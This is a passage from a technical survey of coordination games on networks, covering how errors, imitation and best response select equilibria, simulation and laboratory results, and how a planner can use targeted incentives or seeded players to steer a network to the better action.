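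A square grid and a random network can give opposite results even if every player has four neighbours and the stag hunt payoffs. A player does better with hare when more than a third of their neighbours play it. On the grid, four hare hunters in a square each have two neighbours playing hare, so they keep playing it. A stag hunter beside the square has only one, so hare does not spread without errors. But if one player beside the square switches to hare by mistake, the next player along that side has two neighbours playing hare and also switches, which completes a new row. The error lowers V by 1 and the second switch raises it by 2, so the block is more likely to grow than to shrink. Play can move from all stag to all hare without V ever falling by more than 6, however large the grid. Physicists call this process nucleation.

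On the random network, the barrier grows in proportion to the number of players, so the waiting time grows exponentially. A random network has few short loops, so a growing group of hare hunters keeps meeting players who have only one neighbour in the group. When everyone has k neighbours, Montanari and Saberi's condition for slow convergence is that a player needs more than one of those k to play the risk-dominant action before adopting it. Contagion fails on Morris's infinite tree under the same condition.

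They find a bounded barrier on every network that fits into a space with a fixed number of dimensions, if links are short and players are not packed too densely. But the barrier again grows in proportion to the population if each player on a grid also has a few links to players chosen almost without regard to distance, provided the advantage of the risk-dominant action is small enough. If the extra links mostly go to nearby players, the risk-dominant action spreads through most of the network, but small, densely linked regions still resist it near the end.

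In the examples with ten players, denser links therefore raise the share of time spent in agreement on hare, but also greatly lengthen the wait to get there from all stag. During that wait, play can stay close to an equilibrium that errors will eventually undo. This is called metastability, which *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) studies for the logit rule.

A second reply to the objection is that the errors need not happen at the same time. The two groups of five need three errors to go from all stag to all hare, but after two errors the network can settle into a split and stay there until the third. The wait is therefore of order 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. *Coalitional stochastic stability* credits Ellison (2000) and Naidu and Bowles (2005) with the general point that change is faster when play moves mainly between resting states that are close together.

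### Imitators who make mistakes

Imitators cannot bring back an action that nobody uses, so only errors can take them out of a consensus.

When everyone plays everyone with the same payoff table, imitation and best response have nearly the same threshold for switching actions. In a stag hunt with 30 players, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only if at least 21 players hunt stag. It therefore takes 21 errors to move play away from everyone hunting hare, but only ten to move it away from everyone hunting stag, so occasional errors select hare in the long run. The outcome can change if players interact with fewer people, or if they observe more people than they interact with.

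| Whom the 30 players play | Whose earnings they see | Errors to leave all hare for good | Errors to leave all stag for good | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone's | 21 | 10 | Hare |
| One random partner per round | Everyone's | 2 | 15 | Stag |
| Two neighbours on a ring | Those two neighbours' | 3 | 1 | Hare |
| Two neighbours on a ring | The four nearest players' | 3 | 10 | Stag |

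In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) studied imitators who meet random partners and found that errors select the payoff-dominant action. The argument is simplest if players copy the highest earner of the last round. When A is payoff-dominant, R is the largest of the four payoffs, since R > P > S and R > T. Two stag hunters who meet therefore earn more than any hare hunter, and others start to copy them. With luck in the matching, this can continue until everyone hunts stag. Hare can earn the most only if no two stag hunters meet, which requires at least half the population to hunt hare.

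On the ring, the selected action depends on how far players can see. If they see only their two neighbours, a hare hunter beside a stag hunter earns 5 or 6 while that stag hunter earns at most 4, so a hare hunter never copies stag. A stag hunter keeps hunting stag only if they or a neighbour earn 8 by having stag hunters on both sides. Stag can therefore survive in runs of three or more players, but it spreads only by error.

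From all hare, a lasting run of stag hunters can start only if three adjacent players err before any of them revises correctly. From all stag, a single error creates a hare hunter who earns 6 and keeps hunting hare. More hare hunters can appear one at a time, however long the gaps between errors, until no run of three stag hunters remains and the rest copy hare. Single errors can therefore lead step by step from every other resting state to all hare. In Young's trees, an arrow out of all hare requires three errors, while every other resting state has an outgoing arrow that requires only one. The tree requiring the fewest errors is therefore the one rooted at all hare, because it needs no arrow out of that state.

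Suppose players still play only their two neighbours but also see what the next player on each side earns. Three stag hunters in a row again keep hunting stag, because the middle one earns 8. This time the hare hunters on either side of the run can also see those earnings, so they copy the middle player. The run grows until everyone hunts stag. For play to move from all stag to all hare, errors must break up every run of three stag hunters, which takes one error for every three players.

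Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and Efficiency*, proved a general result of this kind for networks on which players observe some people they do not play. If interaction is not too global and information travels far enough, only the payoff-dominant action can spread from a small group to the whole population, even against a risk-dominant alternative. A few stag hunters can earn high payoffs by playing one another locally, and outsiders who observe them can copy them. On the ring with narrow sight, the players who might learn from those earning 8 cannot see them.

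When error rates stay well above zero, a population may settle close to a consensus without reaching it. *Evolutionary network games* suggests that, under proportional imitation in a coordination game, mistakes can keep a population from reaching either full cooperation or full defection. This happens for a wider range of starting shares as mistakes become more likely.

### Errors in mixed populations

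When coordinators, anticoordinators and imitators all play one another, errors need not select an equilibrium. Rajaee and Ramazi (2024), in *Mixed Populations of Coordinators, Anticoordinators, and Imitators*, study such populations when a player revising its action has a small chance of choosing the opposite of what its rule prescribes. They find that if an equilibrium in which imitators use both actions is stochastically stable, so is an *extreme* one, in which all imitators play the same action.

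The reason is that a divided group of imitators stays put only while the best-paid A-player and the best-paid B-player tie. One imitator's error in the right direction breaks the tie, and the other imitators can then follow one by one without further errors. Leaving the extreme equilibrium they reach also takes at least one error, so if the divided state is stochastically stable, the extreme one must be too. Le and colleagues prove this for populations with one coordination payoff table and one anticoordination table, each used by both best-responders and imitators. They assume that the extreme state next to each divided one is an equilibrium.

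Three of their examples show how much the result leaves open. In a population of nine, there are eight equilibria, but only one is stochastically stable. In that one, one anticoordinator plays A and everyone else plays B. In another equilibrium, only the five coordinators play A, and each sticks with A only while more than 4.5 people play it. If one of them switches to B by mistake, only four A-players remain, and they can then switch to B too.

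In one population of eight, no equilibrium is stochastically stable. When errors are rare, the players spend almost all their time in a fluctuation in which four imitators stay on A, three coordinators stay on B and one anticoordinator keeps switching. The anticoordinator switches to A when only the four imitators play it, then back to B because their own switch has raised the number playing A to five. In another population, with nine players, four equilibria and one fluctuation are all stochastically stable, so letting the error rate go to zero does not select a single outcome.

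### Which errors people make

The models so far assume that the chance of an error is the same in every state or depends on how much payoff the error loses. Bergin and Lipman argue that both assumptions can be misleading. If errors represent experiments, people stuck in the worse equilibrium have much more reason to make them than people who already earn the highest payoff in the game.

Suppose the error rate in their 12-player game is ε when at least five people play B and ε^c when fewer do. Leaving all A still takes five errors and leaving all B still takes eight, but the probabilities are now of order ε^(5c) and ε^8. If c is above 8/5, all A is harder to leave, so errors select A, the payoff-dominant action. As the population grows, the critical value of c falls to 3/2.

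More generally, Bergin and Lipman prove that small error rates can be chosen to bring long-run play as close as one likes to any long-run distribution that was possible without errors. This holds for any process with finitely many states and almost any model of how errors affect it. Errors therefore narrow the prediction only if something restricts how error rates vary across states.

Multiplying the error rate in some states by a fixed factor does not change which states are stochastically stable, because it does not change the powers of ε. At realistic error rates, however, it can change where players spend most of their time. If the 12 players err 1% of the time near all B and 0.05% of the time near all A, they spend about two-thirds of their time at all A, although B is still favoured in the limit of rare errors.

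Uniform and logit errors can also lead to different long-run outcomes. Suppose six players are each linked only to a seventh in the centre, all have the stag hunt payoffs, and they revise one at a time. Under uniform errors, one mistake by the centre can move play from either consensus state to the other, so both are stochastically stable. After a mistaken move to stag, the centre goes back to hare unless at least four of the others have moved to stag before its next turn. After a mistaken move to hare, it stays there if at least two of the others have moved to hare. As errors become rare, play therefore spends 5/8 of its time at all hare and 3/8 at all stag. Under the logit rule, a mistake by the centre lowers its payoff by 12 at all hare but only 6 at all stag, so the share of time at all stag shrinks to zero.

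One can answer Bergin and Lipman without knowing the exact error rates. Suppose a best-responder with m neighbours on hare switches to hare at least as readily as one with m neighbours on stag switches to stag. Then exchanging the two actions in the easiest series of switches from all hare to all stag gives a series from all stag to all hare that is at least as likely. If these two consensus states are the only resting states, errors cannot favour stag. Uniform errors and the logit rule both meet the condition on switching, even though logit error rates vary from state to state.

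The experimenters in Bergin and Lipman's example do not meet this condition, because they err less when they earn more. A logit player's loss from a mistake depends on R − T or P − S, the same differences that decide risk dominance, whereas a satisfied player's reluctance to experiment depends on R and P themselves, which decide payoff dominance.

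## What simulations and experiments show

The convergence theorems cover every starting state, including many that would rarely occur. Simulations usually start from random states, so they give a better idea of where play typically goes. They can also compare updating rules on the same game and network. Experiments can test whether people follow any of these rules.

### Best response on lattices and random networks

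Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated best response with R = 1, P = 0 and many values of S and T. The stag hunts are the games with S between −1 and 0 and T between 0 and 1, and their threshold share is q = −S/(1 − T − S). The networks included regular lattices with four, six or eight neighbours per player, random networks, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few long ones) and scale-free networks (a few hubs with very many neighbours and most players with few). At each step, every player revised with probability 0.1.

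When half the players started on A, the type of network made almost no difference. In the stag hunts, play went to the risk-dominant action, just as it did when everyone was linked to everyone. On a lattice, the results stayed the same when the revision probability was 0.01 and when one random player revised at a time. Running the simulations up to ten times longer did not change them either.

The network mattered more when only a third of the players started on A. If everyone is linked to everyone, A wins from this start only if q is below 1/3. On lattices with four or six neighbours, A won whenever q was below 1/2, which is twice as large a range of stag hunts. When two-thirds started on A, the result was symmetric, with B winning more often on lattices.

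Lattices have this effect because a random start leaves some areas with more A-players than others. Isolated A-players soon switch to B, but dense clusters survive and grow. This is consistent with Morris's result that A cannot spread from a single finite group on the four-neighbour grid unless q is below 1/4, because when a third of the population starts on A, there are many such groups and they can meet.

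On the lattice with eight neighbours, some runs stopped with both actions in use. Roca and colleagues explain this by the shape of the border between the clusters. If S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, q is 3/7, so a player prefers A when at least four of the eight neighbours play it. A B-player beside a straight border has three A-neighbours and an A-player on the other side has five, so neither switches. Diagonal borders are stable for the same reason. But if the border has a step, the B-player in the corner of the step has four A-neighbours and switches, which moves the step along. Whether a run ended in a split therefore depended on the shapes of the clusters that survived the first few time steps. In larger populations, a negligible share of runs ended in a split.

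On random and scale-free networks, starting with a third of players on A also led to A slightly more often than when everyone was linked to everyone. Roca and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. One possible reason is that players can only have a whole number of A-neighbours. With eight neighbours and q between 1/3 and 3/8, a player needs at least three neighbours on A to choose A. If each neighbour plays A with probability 1/3, independently of the others, 53% of players have at least three, so A spreads. When everyone is linked to everyone, A dies out for the same q.

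Best response therefore removes most of the effect of network structure, at least when the two actions start out equally common. Roca and colleagues do not list networks built from separate communities, where splits are easiest to sustain.

### Imitation on the same lattices

Roca and colleagues also compared two kinds of imitation, copying the highest earner and proportional imitation, on lattices and on random networks in which everyone had the same number of neighbours. Half the players started on A. Results on lattices and random networks differed significantly only when the lattice was highly clustered, as it is with eight neighbours. Clustering then helped A in the stag hunts under both rules.

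On the eight-neighbour lattice, the update rule can determine whether a straight border moves and in which direction. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, a B-player at the border earns 0.6 and would earn 0 by switching to A, so a best-responder stays on B. The A-players at the border have five A-neighbours each and earn 3.2, so a B-player who copies the highest-earning neighbour switches to A. If T is 0.8 instead, the two rules move the border in opposite directions. The B-player at the border earns 2.4, still less than 3.2, so imitators still copy A. But the A-players at the border could earn 4 by switching, so best-responders among them switch to B.

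In all these stag hunts, T is greater than P, so the payoffs are not opponent-coordinating and the theorem that imitators always settle does not apply. The theorem for best-responders who take turns still applies.

Differences between update rules had already led two studies to apparently contradictory results. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli used proportional imitation and reported that a lattice reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game, which has anticoordination payoffs. A year later, Sysi-Aho and colleagues repeated the study with best response and found that cooperation survived even where it was very costly. Roca and colleagues reproduced both results on the same lattice. Under best response, cooperation averaged over all the snowdrift games was as high on the lattice as when every player was linked to every other. Under proportional imitation, the lattice reduced cooperation in the snowdrift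 games but greatly increased it in the stag hunts.

### When hubs need no more support than anyone else

Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez (2014), in *Dynamics to equilibrium in Network Games*, compared proportional imitation with best response in a different coordination game. An A-player pays a cost c once and receives α from each A-neighbour, while a B-player always earns 0. A is the best response when more than c/α neighbours play it. A is most attractive to hubs because everyone needs the same number of A-neighbours, not the same share. Players with fewer than c/α neighbours always prefer B.

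Cimini and colleagues averaged their simulation results over 20 runs, with c = 1/2, half the players starting on A, and a tenth of all players revising in each round. On random networks, both rules produced an abrupt change from B to A as α increased. When players have nine neighbours on average, a simple approximation that treats every player as having an average neighbourhood puts the change at α = 1/9. A player then needs 4.5 A-neighbours, half the average number of neighbours. Under proportional imitation the change came at a somewhat smaller α, and the approximation improved as the average number of neighbours grew.

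Above this point, proportional imitators all ended on A, but best-responders often settled with some players still on B. At α = 0.12, a player needs at least five A-neighbours for A to be the best response, and about 5% of players on such a random network have fewer than five neighbours. Best-responders with so few neighbours play B, while imitators play A at a loss because once everyone is on A they have nobody on B to copy. The imitators' consensus on A is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

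The approximation in *Evolutionary network games* also gives a range of α in which both rules lead to the worse outcome. If players have nine neighbours on average and half of them start on A, everyone ends on B when α is between 1/18 and 1/9, although the average payoff would be higher if everyone played A.

On scale-free networks, the share of A-players rose gradually with α under both rules. Under proportional imitation, the lowest α at which A survived fell towards zero as the network grew. Larger scale-free networks have larger hubs, and a large enough hub can cover the cost of A even when each A-neighbour adds very little. Other players then copy the hub. When hubs are linked mostly to other hubs, A survives among them at a lower α but needs a higher α to reach players with few neighbours, so the share of A-players rises more gradually.

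### When players prefer different actions

In the simulations for *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences*, some players prefer action A and others prefer B. To calculate a player's payoff, add one to the number of neighbours who chose the same action, then multiply the total by a factor that is larger for the player's preferred action. The ratio of the larger factor to the smaller ranges from 1 to 2. When the ratio is just above 1, a player with six neighbours needs at least three of them to play its preferred action before it will do the same. When the ratio is close to 2, it needs only two.

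Most of the simulations had 100 players. When 60% preferred B and the ratio was close to 1, best-responders all ended up playing B. When the ratio was close to 2, many of those who preferred A kept playing it, so the network stayed split. Adding links made consensus more common but also left more players choosing the action they liked less. With 1,000 players, splits almost disappeared, except on scale-free networks and on random networks with only about five neighbours per player.

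Under proportional imitation on random networks, splits appeared only when the two preferences were about equally common. On scale-free networks, they appeared for almost every combination of payoffs and preferences. These results average only 10 runs, compared with 20 or 50 for best response, because imitators sometimes took much longer to reach equilibrium.

### Runs that look unsettled

If a simulation ends with both actions in use, play may have stopped at a split equilibrium, as it does on the eight-neighbour lattice, or players may still be switching. Averages over runs can also be misleading, since an average of 50% on A could mean that half the runs ended in all A and half in all B.

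Simultaneous best response can cycle between two states only because all players revise at the same time. Roca et al. and Cimini et al. avoid these cycles by letting only some players revise at each step.

The intermediate shares that Cimini and colleagues found for imitators on scale-free networks have a different cause. Proportional imitators stop switching only when linked A-players and B-players earn the same. Here an A-player with x A-neighbours earns αx − c and a B-player earns 0. These payoffs are rarely equal, so a connected network that contains both actions is almost never at rest. The share of A-players may look steady while individuals continue to switch, and a longer run might still end in consensus.

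The same is probably true of many of the splits under conflicting preferences, because players on a scale-free network have very different numbers of neighbours and so are unlikely to have equal incomes.

Actions in a simulation can also keep changing after play has settled because researchers intervene, not because of the revision rule. Whenever play reached a Nash equilibrium, Cimini and colleagues changed one randomly chosen player's action to see which other equilibria the network could reach.

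### How often people best-respond

Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, analysed a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks. They found that 96% of decisions were myopic best responses. People deviated less often when deviating would lower their payoff more.

If all of a player's neighbours already play the same action as the player, every rule in this report prescribes the same choice. In any experiment where groups mostly agree, a high percentage of choices will therefore fit several rules at once, so the 96% figure does not show that people were best-responding rather than imitating.

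The deviations became rarer as the payoff lost by deviating grew, so they fit the logit rule better than the assumption that all errors are equally likely. But they also varied with the payoffs people had received, in patterns that Mäs and Nax relate to trial and error. This is close to Bergin and Lipman's objection that people may experiment more when they are doing badly.

Mäs and Nax found little evidence that deviations clustered in time or among neighbours, which supports the usual assumption that errors are independent, but some people deviated more than others. At a deviation rate of 4%, a group of 25 people who all choose in every round would average one deviation per round, so results about the limit of very rare errors may not describe such a group well.

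### Groups that earn more by agreeing

Other experiments pay people only if the whole group agrees. Kearns, Judd and colleagues, in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, ran 81 such experiments in a single session with 36 students. Each student chose red or blue, could change colour at any time, and saw only their neighbours' current colours and a crude progress bar. If all 36 chose the same colour within a minute, everyone earned money, but some earned more for red and others more for blue. A student might get $1.25 for one colour and $0.75 for the other, or $1.50 and $0.50.

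The groups succeeded in 55 of the 81 experiments, taking 43.9 seconds on average. Each network had about 101 links, so differences in success came from how the links were arranged and from the incentives.

In 54 of the experiments, half the students preferred one colour and half preferred the other. The groups agreed in 11 of 27 trials when the links were random and in 20 of 27 when the network had hubs. They also agreed more often when most links joined people with opposite preferences (14 of 18 trials) than when most links joined people with the same preference or the two kinds of link were balanced (17 of 36). This fits the theory that a split lasts only if the two sides are cohesive enough.

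In the other 27 experiments, a minority of 6, 9 or 14 students preferred one colour and occupied the best-connected positions. The groups agreed in 24 of these experiments, always on the minority's colour.

Groups agreed least often when both sides had strong preferences, in 14 of 27 trials, compared with 19 when both sides had weak preferences. When only one side had strong preferences, 22 of 27 groups agreed, 18 of them on that side's colour.

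Kovarik, Mengel and Romero (2010), in *(Anti-) Coordination in Networks*, also found that hubs can help people coordinate. Their participants played a two-player game with each neighbour on a fixed network. Coordination succeeded far more often when people had unequal numbers of neighbours, with the network's other features held constant.

Roca and colleagues had suggested that real people might behave more like best-responders than imitators, in which case network structure would matter less. Structure mattered a great deal in these experiments, but those by Kearns and colleagues measured whether a group agreed within a minute, while the simulations measured where play ended after a long time. A rule can lead to the same final action on two networks but take much longer on one of them.

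Two later studies recruited smaller groups online and limited play to 50 rounds. *Local majority-with-inertia rule can explain global consensus dynamics* (Gaisbauer, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese, 2022) studied 342 networks of seven people. Everyone earned a bonus if the group agreed, and the bonus shrank by one cent per round. In 103 of the networks, one person (the leader) received an extra 50 cents if the group agreed on a particular colour. In another 120, two people had this incentive for opposite colours. *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* (Gradwohl, Strandburg-Peshkin and Giese, 2023) studied 244 networks of six people, all of whom had an extra incentive for one colour or the other.

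| Experiment | Networks | Agreed | Ran out of time | Lost a participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues | 81 of 36 people | 68% | 32% | – |
| Gaisbauer and colleagues, one leader | 103 of 7 people | 76% | 5% | 19% |
| Gaisbauer and colleagues, two opponents | 120 of 7 people | 65% | 3% | 33% |
| Gradwohl and colleagues | 244 of 6 people | 69% | 5% | 26% |

The success rates were similar, but groups failed for different reasons. The online studies stopped a group when anyone dropped out. Among groups that continued to the end, well over 90% agreed in both studies. In the experiments by Kearns and colleagues, every failed group ran out of time. Some of those groups might have agreed a little later, since successful groups often needed most of the minute. In one experiment, the students were close to agreeing on one colour for a long time, then all switched to the other after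 about 50 seconds.

Gaisbauer and colleagues found that groups agreed faster on networks with 14 links than on networks with 8. When two people wanted opposite colours, groups on random networks agreed no faster with 14 links than with 8. A single leader did not speed up agreement, but when a group with a leader agreed, it chose the leader's colour 73% of the time.

Gradwohl and colleagues let some participants choose their own links. They avoided people who already agreed with them and preferred those who disagreed or whose choices they had not seen. Their groups reached consensus faster than groups with fixed links. When four people preferred one colour and two preferred the other, 84% of the groups that reached consensus settled on the majority's colour.

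### Testing the rule behind the choices

Many rules can lead to agreement, so success rates like those from Kearns and colleagues and from Kovarik and colleagues are not enough to show which rule people follow. Mäs and Nax tested a rule by comparing individual decisions with best responses. Gradwohl and colleagues estimated what influenced people's choices and found that people tended to repeat their previous choice and to give up their preferred colour when most of those they observed chose the other. The same percentage majority had more influence when people observed more others, which would not happen if people responded only to whether that percentage passed a fixed threshold.

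Gaisbauer and colleagues compared how well seven rules predicted people's choices of colour. For people with no preferred colour, the best rule was to follow the majority of neighbours and keep the current colour in a tie. It correctly predicted about three choices in four. Copying one random neighbour did better than chance but worse than following the majority. People with a preferred colour mostly stuck to it, but were more likely to give it up as time passed or as more of their neighbours chose the other colour.

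Following the majority and keeping the current colour in a tie is the same as best response with a threshold share of one half. But the payoffs in these experiments do not directly imply this rule. People earn nothing for matching a neighbour unless the whole group agrees, so someone in a stable local majority may have good reason to try the other colour. Gaisbauer and colleagues found that people became more willing to leave a stable majority that had not led to consensus. This may help explain why the rule predicted only three-quarters of choices there, while best response accounted for 96% in Mäs and Nax's experiment.

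Departures from majority-following can help a group reach consensus. Strict majority-followers can stay split forever when a single person connects two close-knit groups. Gaisbauer and colleagues tested a network of this shape, and its players reached consensus about as fast as those on random networks with the same number of links. Their simulations of whole groups without preferred colours made the most accurate predictions when each simulated player chose at random 10% of the time.

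None of the three consensus experiments can separate best response from copying the highest earner, because participants saw their neighbours' colours but not their earnings. A suitable experiment would pay people for each match, show them what their neighbours earn and put them in situations where the two rules lead to different choices. In the stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, suppose a stag hunter has four neighbours on stag and one on hare. The player earns 16 from stag and would earn 14 from hare. If the neighbour on hare has eight neighbours on stag, it earns 24. If none of the stag hunters earns more than 16, a best-responder would keep hunting stag, but a player who copies the highest earner would switch to hare.

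## Steering a network with incentives

A network of stag hunters can settle on hare even though everyone would earn twice as much hunting stag. A planner can pay players for choosing stag (A) over hare (B), but has to decide whom to pay and how much, and would like the result not to depend on who revises first. The order of revision doesn't affect the result if the payments start when the network is at an equilibrium and all the revision rules are monotone, meaning that a player who would choose A would still do so if more players chose A.

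### Payments that start from an equilibrium

Suppose the planner offers some players extra income whenever they play A. Riehl and colleagues prove that no player then switches from A to B, that at most n switches occur, and that every persistent order leads to the same final state.

At an equilibrium, nobody wants to switch. Payments only make A more attractive, so at first only B-players can want to switch. Each switch to A raises the number of A-players, which under monotone rules cannot make anyone playing A want B. Each player therefore switches at most once.

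To see why the order doesn't matter, suppose some players switch under one persistent order but never under a second, and let j be the first of them to switch. Everyone who switched before j under the first order also switches at some point under the second. Once they have, j has at least as strong an incentive to choose A as it had when it switched under the first order. So j switches at its next turn, which contradicts the assumption.

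The proof also works if several players move at once or if links run one way. Sakhaei and colleagues extend it to more than two actions, using their wider definition of a monotone rule.

The result fails if play doesn't start at an equilibrium. Three stag hunters in a row who start on A, B, A can end on all A or all B, depending on who moves first, even with a payment of 0.1 per neighbour. The three players in the one-way ring can cycle forever if they take turns in a fixed order and the payments are too small to change anyone's choice. If turns are random, a planner can avoid both problems by waiting until play settles before introducing payments.

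With coordination payoffs, the planner can stop paying once everyone plays A, because everyone playing A is an equilibrium even without payments. If only part of the network has switched, some players may return to B when the payments end.

### One reward for everyone

The simplest policy is to add the same reward r to R and S in every player's table, so that an A-player with d neighbours receives dr per round. For a best-responder with *a* neighbours on A,

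u(A) − u(B) = K(a − θ) + dr,

so A is better when r > K(θ − a)/d. The reward lowers the player's threshold share by r/K.

A higher reward never leaves fewer players on A, so there is a critical value r* above which everyone ends on A. It must be one of finitely many values, because *a* is a whole number and a best-responder's choice can change only where r equals K(θ − a)/d. The planner can therefore find r* by binary search:

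1. List the possible values for all players, together with 0, from lowest to highest.
2. Take the middle value and simulate play with a slightly higher reward, in any order, until nobody wants to switch.
3. If everyone is on A, discard the higher values. Otherwise, discard this value and all lower ones.
4. Repeat with the values that remain.

With 1,000 values this takes about ten simulations, each with at most n switches. One simulation is enough to test a reward only because of the result on the order of turns.

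For imitators with opponent-coordinating payoffs, the reward matters when it lets an A-player earn more than the B-player whose income was keeping a neighbour on B. Riehl and colleagues therefore use the values (uᵢ − uⱼ)/dⱼ, where uᵢ and uⱼ are possible incomes of a B-player i and an A-player j who are both visible to the same person. If all imitators start on B, no reward works, because nobody has an A-player to copy. Sakhaei and colleagues show that the binary search also works for mixtures of best-responders and imitators. If such a mixed network is connected, a high enough reward works even when everyone starts on B, because the best-responders switch first and the imitators can copy them.

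### Paying selected players

A uniform reward also goes to people who already play A and to people who would have followed their neighbours without it. The planner can usually save money by offering different amounts. Let pᵢ be the total that player i receives per round for playing A. A best-responder on B switches when

pᵢ > K(θᵢ − aᵢ).

The planner has to influence imitators indirectly. To make an imitator j switch from B to A, the planner pays one of j's A-playing neighbours enough to earn more than j and every other B-player that j can see.

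Finding the cheapest set of payments means comparing the possible sequences of players to pay, which takes too long on a large network. Cao (2023), in *Control of network coordination games*, conjectures that the exact problem is computationally hard. Riehl and colleagues instead choose one player at a time:

1. For each player worth considering, find the smallest payment that would make somebody switch to A.
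2. Simulate play after that payment until it settles, and measure the benefit.
3. Make the payment with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.
4. Repeat from the new equilibrium until everyone is on A or the budget runs out.

In *iterative potential-to-reward optimization* (IPRO), the benefit is the rise in a function that is highest when everyone plays A. For imitators, Riehl and colleagues count each player's neighbours on A and add up the counts. Each A-player adds their number of neighbours to this total, so a new A-player with ten neighbours adds ten times as much as one with a single neighbour. In Sakhaei and colleagues' version for best-responders, a new A-player adds one less than their number of neighbours.

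Sakhaei and colleagues propose *iterative number-to-reward optimization* (INRO), which counts each new A-player once. They present it as a method for populations without a known potential function, such as mixtures of best-responders and imitators. A planner could also use IPRO for such a mixture, because once payments start from an equilibrium, every switch is also towards A, and the count that IPRO uses for imitators would rise there too.

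Both methods use the ratio benefit/cost^β, where a higher β favours cheaper payments. A full run takes at most on the order of n³ steps.

### Five players worked by hand

In one of the networks from the section on imitation, players 1, 2 and 3 are linked in a row, players 3, 4 and 5 form a triangle, and everyone has the payoffs R = 2, P = 3 and S = T = 0.

Suppose first that all five are best-responders and start on B. Here K is 5 and the threshold share is 3/5, so a player with d neighbours, *a* of them on A, needs a payment above 3d − 5a to switch to A. If this number is negative, the player switches without payment.

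A uniform reward must exceed 3 per neighbour, because someone has to switch to A while all their neighbours still play B. Once everyone plays A, the planner pays this reward twice for each of the five links, which comes to more than 30 per round. Selected payments cost far less. Each must slightly exceed the amount given below.

| Method | Players paid, in order | Payments | Switch unpaid | Total |
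|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRO with β = 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 1, 4, 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Most neighbours first | 3, 2, 4 | 9, 1, 1 | 1, 5 | 11 |
| Cheapest possible | 4, 5, 2 | 6, 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 8 |

INRO starts with player 1, who needs an incentive of only 3. Player 2 then has one of two neighbours on A and needs 6 − 5 = 1. Player 3 has one of three neighbours on A and needs 9 − 5 = 4. After that, player 4 needs 1, and player 5 switches to A without an incentive.

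The cheapest plan starts by paying player 4 to switch to A, although this costs 6 and leads nobody else to switch. Player 5 then needs only 1 to switch, and once both play A, player 3 switches without payment. INRO does not find this plan because it evaluates each payment by its immediate effect, and neither player 4 nor player 5 alone is enough to make player 3 switch.

The potential function V from the section on errors gives a lower bound on the total payment. V is 5 × 3 = 15 when all five play B and 5 × 2 = 10 when all play A. A payment pᵢ adds pᵢ to the potential when player i is on A. Each best-response switch raises the potential, so the payments must total at least 5 to move everyone from B to A. The cheapest plan costs 3 more than this bound because player 3 gains 1 and player 1 gains 2 from their unpaid switches, and the planner can't recover those gains.

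Now suppose the five players are imitators in the equilibrium described earlier, with players 1, 2 and 3 on A and players 4 and 5 on B. Players 4 and 5 can see only one A-player, player 3, who earns 1 less than they do. If the planner pays player 3 slightly more than 1, both switch to A. No payment to player 1 or 2 would work, because neither has a neighbour on B. A uniform reward r would have to exceed 1/3, since player 3 collects it three times, and the total paid when everyone plays A would then exceed 10/3.

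The planner must know which rule the players follow. If the five players in this second example used best response, player 3 would need a payment of more than 4 to stay on A. With a payment of just over 1, player 3 would move to B, players 2 and 1 would follow, and everyone would end on B, the action the planner wanted to remove.

### How close the methods come to the cheapest plan

Riehl and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing whom to pay in networks of imitators. They placed players at random in a square and linked those within a certain distance of each other. With 20 players, they could also find the cheapest plan by exhaustive search. One test used 500 networks ranging from sparse to dense, and the other used 500 networks for each of several levels of variation in the players' payoffs.

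| Whom the planner pays next | Average incentive, sparse to dense networks | Average incentive, varied payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A random player | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| The player who raises the potential most | 0.075 | 0.131 |
| The A-player who earns most | 0.067 | 0.121 |
| The player with most neighbours | 0.066 | 0.120 |
| The player who costs least | 0.065 | 0.119 |
| The player with the best ratio (IPRO, β = 1) | 0.064 | 0.117 |
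| Cheapest plan | 0.063 | 0.116 |

IPRO cost 1% to 2% more than the cheapest plan, while random choice cost 37% more in the first test and 23% more in the second. But paying the player who costs least, or the one with the most neighbours, came within about 5% of the cheapest plan. In another test on networks of various sizes, with about four neighbours per player, IPRO and choosing by number of neighbours both averaged 0.046, against 0.090 for random choice. Networks built by linking nearby players have few large hubs, so these results don't show how the methods compare when a few players have most of the links.

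Denser networks needed much smaller incentives, and Riehl and colleagues suggest this is because high earners have more influence when more people can see them. They also found that selected payments saved a great deal compared with a uniform reward. This saving shrank as networks of imitators grew, whereas they had found that it increased with size in networks of best-responders. *Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks* reports near-optimal payments in simulations of best-responders too. The method could also work well in anti-coordination games, although the guarantee about the final state depends on monotone rules.

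Sakhaei and colleagues compared INRO with other methods on networks of best-responders, imitators, or a mix of the two. They used 100 networks with 5 to 15 players to compare it with exhaustive search, and 100 with 20 to 140 players to see the effect of size. INRO came close to the cheapest plan, and it did about as well as IPRO, sometimes better, where both were available. In a third test, they fixed the budget and counted how many of 100 players ended on A.

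### Choosing players' actions directly

A planner may be able to fix some players' actions, for instance by giving them a product for free, instead of paying them to switch. Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020), in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, look for the smallest set of players who, if they always play A, lead all the other best-responders to play A too.

Testing whether a given set of players can bring the whole network to A is easy. The set's members start on A and everyone else starts on B, then any player willing to play A switches, until no one else is willing. Because the rule is monotone, the order of switching doesn't matter and nobody needs to switch back. The set fails only if switching stops at a group of B-players cohesive enough to resist, as described in the section on splits.

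The size of the smallest set depends heavily on the network. Suppose each player follows the majority of their neighbours, and may move to A if there is a tie.

- If 100 players all have links to one another, the planner needs 50 of them.
- If the same 100 players form a 10-by-10 grid, the 10 players on a diagonal are enough. Each player next to the diagonal has two neighbours on it and at most four in all, so A spreads outwards one diagonal at a time.
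- On a path or ring, any single player is enough.
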